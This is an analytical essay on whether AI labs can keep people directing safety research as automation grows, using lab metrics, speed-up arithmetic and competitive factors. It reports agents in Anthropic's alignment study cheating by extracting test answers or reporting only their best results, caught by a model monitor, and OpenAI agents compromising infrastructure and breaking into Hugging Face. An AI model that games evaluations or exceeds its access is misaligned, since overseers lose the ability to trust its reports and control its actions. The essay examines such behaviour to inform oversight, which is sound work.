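# Keeping humans in charge of AI safety research while competitors automate theirs

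## What human direction of safety research means, and how much the labs have automated

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Their safety research aims to make the systems behave as their developers intend and to detect when they don't, and its core is called alignment research. Until about 2025, people did nearly all of this work. The labs now give a growing share of it to AI systems, which write code, run experiments and, in some projects, also come up with the experiments.

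Automating AI research far enough leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports having reached that point. A lab wary of that outcome could automate its capabilities research and keep people in charge of its safety research. Whether it could keep doing so while its rivals let AI run their safety research depends partly on speed and money, and partly on what rivals, auditors and governments do. It also depends on what "in charge" means, since a person who approves forty AI-written reports a day has the final say but hardly directs the research.

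### The steps of a research project

A research project has five steps. The first is choosing the question, and the second is designing an experiment that bears on it. The third is running the experiment, which in AI mostly means writing code, training or prompting models, and watching for crashes. The fourth is judging whether the result is real, whether it answers the question, and whether it would hold for a bigger model. The fifth is deciding what to change because of the result, for instance whether to retrain a model, delay a release or drop the whole line of work.

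Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 safety project that divided the steps of research between people and Claude agents. The project tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and passed findings to one another. The score measured progress from how well the weak supervisor does by itself to how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 in computing costs. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a kind of problem that a high rubric score can hide and that judging the results is supposed to reveal.

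Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a finer division in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The paper splits a frontier lab's research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and then into more than sixty tasks. The "decide" phase includes both choosing what to work on and later deciding what to continue and where the resources go, which should be kept separate here. The labs have begun to report their numbers in Epoch's terms, so the scheme comes up again below.

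### Who holds which step

Under human direction, people choose the research questions, judge the results and decide what the lab acts on. AI may do everything in between, including designing and running the experiments. Under full automation, AI systems also choose the questions and judge the results, and people at most read reports. A lab can therefore be under human direction even if its employees haven't written any code for a year. The April project counts as human-directed by this definition.

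Anthropic draws nearly the same boundary between two possible futures. In the first, AI does most of the development work while "humans continue to set research directions and judge results". In the second, AI systems build their successors, and people shift most of their effort to overseeing and checking a "virtual lab" that AI runs. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the first as the likely next stage. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes the second from the position of the person nominally in charge. An AI-written report on the next generation of models arrives, and another arrives before this person has finished reading it. People don't have enough attention to follow hundreds of thousands of agents, so the person in charge depends on the agents to learn what the agents did.

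Human and automated work are hardest to separate at the judging step. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents looked for remedies for ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers found that Claude could cheat by extracting the test answers from a remote server or by reporting only its best results. To catch this, they had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts, and it found cheating attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%. People therefore relied partly on a model's reading to judge the work. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to show in its written reasoning, but it says this might not hold for future models.

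People still make the judgments that AI prepares if they can overrule the AI using evidence other than its own summary. This is a workable test. When staff cannot do so, their sign-off is a formality and the arrangement counts as full automation, whatever the organization chart shows. In a mixed case, a lab might let AI pick the questions while people still judge every answer, which is no longer human direction but is well short of full automation.

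The decision at the end of a project is the easiest step to leave with people, because it comes up less often and involves the whole company. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with heavy restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. People made these decisions, but they could decide well only because somebody had already judged correctly what the agents had done.

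### Safety research and capabilities research, directed separately

A lab can have people direct both its capabilities research and its safety research, only one of them, or neither. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI R&D as work that improves what AI systems can do. Under that definition, safety research is a separate activity with its own degree of automation. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open empirical question whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people's ability to oversee the work can keep pace. They propose metrics for both because the existing data, mostly AI models' test scores, may not capture them.

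| Who directs safety research | Who directs capabilities research | What the lab is doing |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | AI carries out much of the work, and people steer all of it |
| **People** | **AI** | **The policy at issue, when the lab automates at home** |
| AI | People | The lab spends its automation on safety first and holds back the rest |
| AI | AI | Full automation throughout, the route to recursive self-improvement |

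A lab can decide how much of its own research to automate but not how much its rivals automate, so the policy has two versions. In the first, the lab lets AI run its capabilities research while people direct its safety research. Its safety researchers must then study models that change quickly and that no person designed in detail, and they risk falling behind their own colleagues' output. In the second, people direct all of the lab's research while rivals automate their capabilities research and perhaps their safety research as well, and the company as a whole risks falling behind.

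In practice, safety and capabilities research share tools, staff and machines. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". A lab that automated its capabilities research but kept humans in charge of its safety research would be declining to use a system in one department that it already used in another. Some projects also belong to both departments. For example, training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and more useful. A lab could automate such work and still formally keep the policy by classifying the work as capabilities research.

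### What "stable" means

A policy is stable if a lab has no reason to abandon it, given what its rivals and governments do. The idea comes from game theory, where an equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Even a set of choices that would benefit everyone is not an equilibrium if each player would gain by being the one who breaks it.

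Stability in this sense is a stricter requirement than feasibility. If a lab's founders believed in human direction, they could keep it up for a year or two at a loss, which would make the policy feasible but unstable. Stability also doesn't imply safety, since an industry in which every lab had automated everything might be stable and still disastrous. "Better" means better by the lab's own values, so a company that cares a great deal about avoiding a catastrophe may keep a policy that a company chasing revenue would drop. Because the definition includes rivals and governments, a policy's stability can also depend on the laws in force and the lab's competitive position. The same policy can be stable for a lab that is far ahead and unstable for one that is level with two competitors.

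### Anthropic's figures

Most of what is known about how much the labs have automated comes from their own publications. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code merged (accepted) into the company's working codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

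The eightfold figure, based on lines of code, measures only the quantity of code, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, adds that coding is only part of a researcher's job. He still calculates that, if the code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

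The 80% figure and the eightfold increase don't measure who chose what the code was for. Anthropic reports that large gaps persist in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, and that people still supply the goals. In a more direct test, its researchers took 129 moments from real work sessions when a person had gone off on a detour, showed models only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the person did. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

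Those moments were selected because the person had chosen badly. In a second set of 127 moments, where the person's move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Models with this record can give a useful second opinion but are still some way from being able to direct research. The test also covers steps within an investigation that a person had begun, which is closer to designing experiments than to choosing questions. Still, the models are improving, and Anthropic suspects that they will eventually acquire "research taste", as they have other skills they once lacked.

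In September 2026 the company followed up with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers three things: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The number that drew attention was 26%. That is the share of Anthropic's model research and development that Claude now leads, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leads" has a specific meaning, and it comes from the scale of 0 to 5 on which Epoch AI rates each research task:

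- At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the calls and stitches the pieces together.
- At 4, AI "leads": it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- At 5, AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement.

The 26% covers work in which a person still makes the request and approves the outcome, so it is compatible with human direction, and would be even at 90%. The total doesn't show which tasks have moved up the scale. People could still be directing the research if every task in building and running experiments reached 5. But if only the few tasks in which somebody picks the questions and weighs the results reached 5, people would no longer be directing it, and the overall percentage might barely move. Epoch AI also describes its ratings as quite subjective, which is a reason to give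 more weight to changes in such a figure than to its level.

### OpenAI's figures and its target for 2028

OpenAI instead measures how much work agents do alongside each employee. Before June 2026, coding agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a day. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI gives the recent growth rate in its title, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

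These figures all measure inputs. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the count as one that succeeds, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its usage numbers. The agents also need a good deal of steering, with at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This fits the company's statement that people set its priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy", but it is weak support because OpenAI measured the volume of text the agents produced, and a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence. OpenAI also does not divide these totals between safety research and capabilities research, so they do not show whether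 people steer one more closely than the other.

OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", on November 18, 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that humans remain central.

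OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it reaffirmed in the same week that its chief scientist called for a slowdown. Other labs are moving in the same direction. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that at his company xAI "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" on model improvement.

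OpenAI writes that its automated researcher will work "under human supervision" and is meant for alignment as well as for deep learning in general. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher, unlike the intern, could set its own research questions. If both descriptions are right, OpenAI plans to have a system by early 2028 that could take over choosing the questions in safety research while people supervise it. That would fit the company's wording, but people would be directing the research only if they kept choosing the questions themselves, even though the system could choose them faster.

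## How much speed is lost when people keep the decisions

Human direction costs time because agents that could carry on have to wait for a person. Amdahl's law gives the size of the loss. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up, and the same arithmetic fits a research project that people and AI share. Let h be the share of the original work time that people keep, and let a be the number of times faster that AI does the rest. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

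1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, ten of which they spend on decisions they don't want to give up. If AI does the other 90 days of work 20 times faster, that work takes 4.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5, which is 6.9 times faster than before. The decisions now take up more than two-thirds of the project's time, up from a tenth. If AI made the decisions too, at the same pace, the project would take five days and go 20 times faster. As long as people keep the decisions, the speed-up can never pass 10, however fast the AI is, because the decisions still take ten days.

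| How much faster AI does its part | People keep 10% | People keep 2% | People keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 20 times | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

Dividing the fully automated speed by the human-directed speed gives 1 + h(a − 1), which is how many times as long the work takes when people keep a share h of it and AI is a times faster than they are. The same division of labor therefore causes a longer relative delay as AI gets faster. A lab whose people keep 10% of the work takes 1.3 times as long as a fully automated one if AI is four times faster, and 2.9 times as long if AI is 20 times faster. To stay at 1.3 while AI's speed rose from 4 to 20, the lab would have to cut the human share from 10% to about 1.6%.

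A reasonable guess for a at present is about ten on work that doesn't involve long machine runs. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two to three days. Assuming eight-hour working days, that is 8 to 12 times faster. One Anthropic employee says implementing and testing ideas is faster by an order of magnitude. Anthropic selected both examples of its own product doing well, so ten may be too high for ordinary work.

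Much research involves long machine runs, though, and AI can't speed those up. An agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the model still has to train, and other experiments need the same processors. If scarce computing power limits a, the speed-up from automation, to 4, human direction reduces the overall speed-up from 4 to 3.1, a far smaller loss than the fall from 20 to 6.9. People can also do much of their thinking while the machines run.

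Economists use a formula in which progress depends on both labor and computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which makes software progress proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power is fixed and labor moves at the two speeds from the 100-day example, labor that is 6.9 times faster yields 2.9 times the progress, and labor that is 20 times faster yields 5.2 times. The fully automated lab then progresses 1.8 times as fast as the human-directed one, although its labor moves 2.9 times as fast. The exponents come from work on capabilities and may not suit all safety research. A project that consists of reading transcripts and arguing about them needs little computing power, so human direction would slow it by nearly the full factor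 of 2.9.

### When output approaches what reviewers can read

Amdahl's law assumes that the agents stand idle while a person decides. A lab would rather give them other work, and its speed then depends on how many decisions its staff can make in a week. In the example, a person who needs ten days of decisions per project can direct ten projects in 100 days if the agents always have the next one ready. Overlapping projects recovers some of the lost speed, but it also creates a queue of projects waiting for decisions.

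As a reviewer gets busier, delays grow slowly at first and then very fast. In the simplest model, reports reach one reviewer at random times and some take longer to read than others. If a review takes r hours on average and the reviewer is busy for a fraction u of the time, a report gets its verdict an average of r/(1 − u) hours after it arrives. If reviews average one hour, that is two hours when the reviewer is busy half the time, five hours at 80%, ten at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A reviewer who goes from 50% to 90% busy reads 80% more reports, but each report takes five times as long on average to get a verdict.

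Delays grow as reviewers get busier because reviewers can't save up idle time. An hour with no reports doesn't help with the four that arrive together the next morning. A reviewer with half the day free clears those four quickly, while one who is 95% busy has only three spare minutes an hour for them. Once reports arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the backlog grows every day until the lab stops some agents or reviewers stop reading properly, which is easier to do and harder to notice.

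Reviewers at AI labs could run out of time quickly. Agent use at OpenAI has been doubling roughly every month, and if the number of results that need a verdict grew at that rate, a reviewer who was half busy one month would have no time left the next. The real rate is probably slower, because agent hours don't translate directly into finished results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated reviewer now checks every proposed change to its codebase. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the automated reviewer is a useful first filter, but it would still have missed most of them.

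A better option is to review less of the work. If a team of agents tries 150 methods and a person needs an hour to check each, checking them all takes nearly four working weeks. Checking only the method the lab means to use takes an hour, or a day if the person is thorough. This saving depends on having a trustworthy way to rank the 150, which some kinds of safety research lack.

### How fast a lab goes with people still in charge

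METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. People there were still choosing most of what to try, so the estimate is a rough measure of how fast a human-directed lab can move. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not try out the unreleased models.

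METR's main calculation compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. It uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The scores of successive models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could still explain the rise as a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived.

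The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the team settled on a factor of about two, relying partly on evidence that Anthropic withheld from the published report. A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

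It is even less certain how much of this acceleration AI caused. METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. But Tadepalli argues that when a lab's researchers speed up, the lab has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments too, and that counting this brings AI's share below 50%. If Tadepalli is right, a lab can keep people in charge and still get a good part of the speedup by buying more processors.

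Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though staff described early signs of this. AI has mostly made people's ideas faster to test. Brinsa cites a researcher there who said staff used to leave some ideas untested when coding one up took a day or two, but now try far more.

Doubling a lab's progress takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Capabilities grow with training compute and with better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double total progress, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments.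 If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up four to nine times. Each successive improvement is also harder to find, so keeping up the new pace for months requires a larger speedup in labor, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff give a similar figure for themselves. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a March poll of 130 research staff, Anthropic had found a median of around four times and suspected the true figure was somewhat lower.

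If research labor moves ten times faster, as Cotra estimates, Amdahl's law implies that people still do tasks that took up at most 10% of the original work time, and only about 5% if AI does its part 20 times faster. On that second assumption, removing people altogether would double the speed of labor, from 10 to 20 times the original. By Cotra's square-root rule, progress on algorithms would then go about 1.4 times faster. If all these rough numbers hold, that is roughly how much speed a leading lab currently loses by keeping human direction. The loss is real, but much smaller than the gap between a lab that uses AI heavily and one that doesn't.

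Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. By October, human decisions apparently weren't slowing Anthropic severely. However, all of this concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks, and METR did not measure the speed of Anthropic's safety research.

### Experiments that replaced people in part of the work

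In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak models supervising strong ones, two researchers working 40-hour weeks closed 23% of the gap in about a week, or about 80 hours of work. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours. Per hour, the people closed more than twice as much of the gap. This comparison favors them, since the last part of a gap is usually harder to close than the first, but it suggests that the agents' advantage came from their numbers. An agent-hour cost about $22, and a lab can run as many agents at once as its processors allow.

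The agents could use the rubric that people had written to improve their work without asking anyone. But they could not tell from the rubric that the result would not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared people and agents more carefully, on ten alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents at a time worked on one failure in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. The team continued for up to 48 hours. The study measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these measurements, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved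 scored zero. A separate check disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each and wrote up 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents pulled ahead after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

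Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs after every run. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat.

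Another experiment in the same study comes closer to testing human direction. It compared 30 runs that started from a person's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own approach, and the two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, so up to $1,200 worth of an experienced researcher's time produced no measurable improvement.

The experiment tested only a narrow kind of human direction. Agents given a human idea had to try it faithfully but could then drop it, and all the agents read the same human-written literature before they began. People had also decided which failures to work on and how to measure them. The choice of measure mattered, because the agents' methods did not generalize when they worked towards only one benchmark instead of several. The person who insisted on several benchmarks probably contributed more to the result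 than any of the 28 researchers with an idea about training.

Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because they could test whether a fix worked with an objective benchmark. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems that are hard to supervise, where people's flawed judgment lets mistakes through. Much of safety research is hard to supervise. For example, whether a model is hiding something depends on what it believes and intends, which researchers can't determine with a benchmark.

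A research project involves hundreds of small choices about what to try next. Anthropic tested its models on such choices, and its best model beat the person 64% of the time after a known detour but only about 20% of the time when the person's move was already strong. If every comparison the model didn't win counts as a loss, then as a rough rule, the model's choices would win more often than they lose only if people were on a detour more than about two-thirds of the time. Few competent researchers are, so it is better to ask the model for a second opinion when work has stalled, although people on a detour often don't know it.

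### How well models judge research

Safety researchers often have to choose between two proposals before running either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models make this choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a set of safety research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

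Claude Fable 5, the best model, picked the right option in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Almost all the other models scored within the range that chance would explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, so general ability alone evidently isn't enough for this skill.

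TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal led to good research, and experts can agree and still be wrong. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before any discussion. Talking it over and leaving out hesitant verdicts raised this to 68%, and keeping only the pairs with a clear difference in score raised it to 77%. Some of the early disagreement arose simply because someone had misread the proposal. A lab that keeps people in charge but gives each of them ten minutes and no colleague to argue with may get judgments close to the models' level.

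One result suggests the gap could close. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the model seems to have given too much weight to how well each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people.

Models also tend to approve research that they should turn down. When twelve frontier models judged real research proposals under standard prompts, they approved an average of 74% of those that were unsound according to human reviews. Harsher prompts lowered that share but also led the models to reject many more sound proposals. A lab that relied only on such a model to screen projects would approve most of its unsound ones or reject many of its sound ones.

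A lab that relies only on automatic tests can also accept finished work that a person would reject. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the tests.

Agents do well in these studies when an automatic score shows within an hour whether an idea worked, and less well when a knowledgeable person has to decide. If an agent makes a poor choice on a scored task, it wastes half an hour of one processor's time and tries again. On a question without a score, a poor choice can waste months, and the agents' own reports may not reveal it.

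### Which human decisions are worth the wait

These studies test single steps or single projects, mostly on problems whose solutions can be scored. None compares human-directed with fully automated safety research over a whole research program. Whether to keep or drop a particular human decision therefore has to be judged by how often it comes up and how well AI makes it.

People choose the question and how to measure success once per project. This takes little time, and the April and August projects both depended on it. Deciding what to do about a result is equally rare, so people can keep all of these decisions with almost no loss of speed.

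Approving each experiment, by contrast, interrupts the agents every time, fills the reviewers' queue with small items, and seems to add very little on problems with a good metric. The same goes for supplying the opening idea on such problems and for writing code. A lab that required human approval at each of these points would lose a great deal of speed for little benefit.

Judging results well takes people a long time, but the decision is still worth keeping because the models are poor at it. On a problem with a trustworthy score, a person only needs to check the winning method on a larger model. Without a score, the judge has to read the evidence and preferably argue about it with a colleague, and this is where a lab that kept people in charge of safety research would lose the most time. Steering an investigation that has no score causes a delay between these two. People usually choose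 the next step better than the models do, but they can let the agents carry on and step in at intervals.

Suppose the 100-day project contains 50 experiments. People spend two days on the question and the measure, three on judging the final result and deciding what follows from it, and a tenth of a day approving each experiment, or five days in all. If AI does everything else 20 times faster, the project goes 6.9 times faster than before. Handing only the approvals over to AI raises that to 10.3. The difference grows as agents improve, because people run more experiments when each one takes less time. With 150 experiments, the approvals alone would take 15 days, longer than the entire project took with 50, while the question, the measure and the final result would still take five.

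## Whether slower safety research costs a lab its competitive position

A slow safety team can hurt a lab's sales only if something links the two, because customers see the models that capabilities researchers build, not the safety team's backlog. The lab may require the safety team to finish its work on a model before the model goes on sale, or the safety and capabilities teams may depend on the same methods. Researchers may also leave for a lab with fewer limits, and customers or investors may lose patience.

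A lab's safety tax is whatever it gives up to be safer, whether time, money or performance. In 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model, moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, and sold a model that passes some requests to a weaker one. None of these measures resulted from having people direct its safety research, but Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how the market treats a lab that gives something up for safety.

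### When releases wait for safety results

Safety research delays a release if the lab won't release a model until the research is done and the research takes longer than building the next model. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every four months, and each model needs three months of safety work when AI runs all of it, so the safety team keeps up. If human direction makes the work take 1.8 times as long, as in the earlier example with fixed computing power, each model needs 5.4 months. The lab can then release a model every 5.4 months, or keep releasing every four months and leave about a quarter of the safety work undone.

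| Months between new models | Safety work per model | Extra wait if releases wait | Work left undone if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months (AI runs it) | None | None |
| 4 | 5.4 months (people direct it) | 1.4 months | 26% |
| 2 | 3 months (AI runs it) | 1 month | 33% |
| 2 | 5.4 months (people direct it) | 3.4 months | 63% |

A lab with slow safety research must either delay releases until that research is done or accept more risk, because its capabilities research will advance faster than the work meant to make its models safe. If people direct a lab's safety research and the lab reports no loss of speed, it has either found a very efficient way to do that research or released models that it understands less well than it planned to.

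The lower half of the table describes a lab whose capabilities research has doubled in speed, as METR estimates Anthropic's has. Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), set a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

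At that pace, even the fully automated safety team in the table falls behind. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that automated alignment research is important because human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, but that time still matters when AIs do most or all of the work. Automating safety research shortens the delay, but a lab still has to choose between accepting that delay and taking more risk.

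The table assumes that every model needs the same amount of safety work. A lab can shorten the work by reusing some results from the previous model, but it would take longer if the new model were much better at hiding its behavior.

Delaying a model's release also leaves some of the risk in place, because the lab's own researchers keep using the model. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation, and no customer was involved. To avoid such incidents, a lab has to wait before training the model or before giving it wide access to the lab's own systems. Waiting at these earlier stages does more harm to the lab's competitive position. A lab that delays only the sale loses revenue but little technical ground, because its capabilities researchers can use the new model to build the next one, whereas a lab that delays training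 loses technical ground as well as revenue.

### Shared methods and staff

Some safety research makes products better, so a lab that does it slowly may end up with worse products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. The method came largely out of alignment research and became a standard step in building useful chatbots. If a lab's safety team needs an extra two months to stop its agents from faking test results, the lab sells worse agents for those two months.

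Keeping humans in charge of safety research probably does little harm to a lab's competitive position. The failures that customers notice tend to be ones researchers can score, and for these, people can choose the question and the measure and leave the rest to agents. Labs also publish many of their safety methods, including the agents' fixes in Anthropic's August study, and rivals can copy them. Slow work does more damage on problems that researchers can't score, such as whether a model conceals its aims, but solving these seldom improves a lab's product in the short term.

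Safety and capabilities teams also draw on the same people. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the 100 or more employees Anthropic moved had worked on reinforcement learning, pretraining (the long first stage of training) and inference. If their skills carry over, a lab can get through its safety work faster by assigning more people to it. The competitive disadvantage then comes from slower capabilities research, even if safety work never delays a release.

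The most prominent recent departure suggests that the best researchers may not want above all to work at full speed, and so may not leave a lab for being cautious. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. The State of AI, a news site, notes that Coxon had joined earlier in the year for the company's safety reputation and found the work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

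One resignation is little evidence about thousands of employees, and people who leave quietly for a faster lab aren't reported in the news. But a lab that keeps people in charge of safety research depends on a fairly small number of experienced researchers who can judge results, and they are the employees most likely to care whether the lab is careful. Dropping the policy could give them more reason to leave than keeping it.

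### Customers and investors

Customers leave a slower lab when a rival's model is so much better that switching is worth the trouble. According to PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026), a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs persist. The note puts Anthropic's share of enterprise coding at 54% and describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as deeply embedded in customers' software pipelines and compliance rules. Taken literally, that half-life means a six-week delay uses up about 8% to 15% of a benchmark lead, which few customers would notice.

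But customers can move their spending without cancelling anything. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage charges, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's stock-market filing. A firm that has built its tools around Claude can still send its hardest tasks to another company's model next week. Delay therefore does little harm to a lab whose current model is at least as good as its rivals', but the harm grows quickly once the model falls behind.

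The federal government, the customer that punished Anthropic most openly, objected to limits on how it could use the models. Anthropic had refused to allow some lawful uses, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced that he had told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's models.

Investors have less direct power over Anthropic than over most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, a company owned by Anthropic's co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake elects the majority of the board. Shareholders who dislike a slow safety policy can't vote it out, but they can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones when Anthropic next needs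 money.

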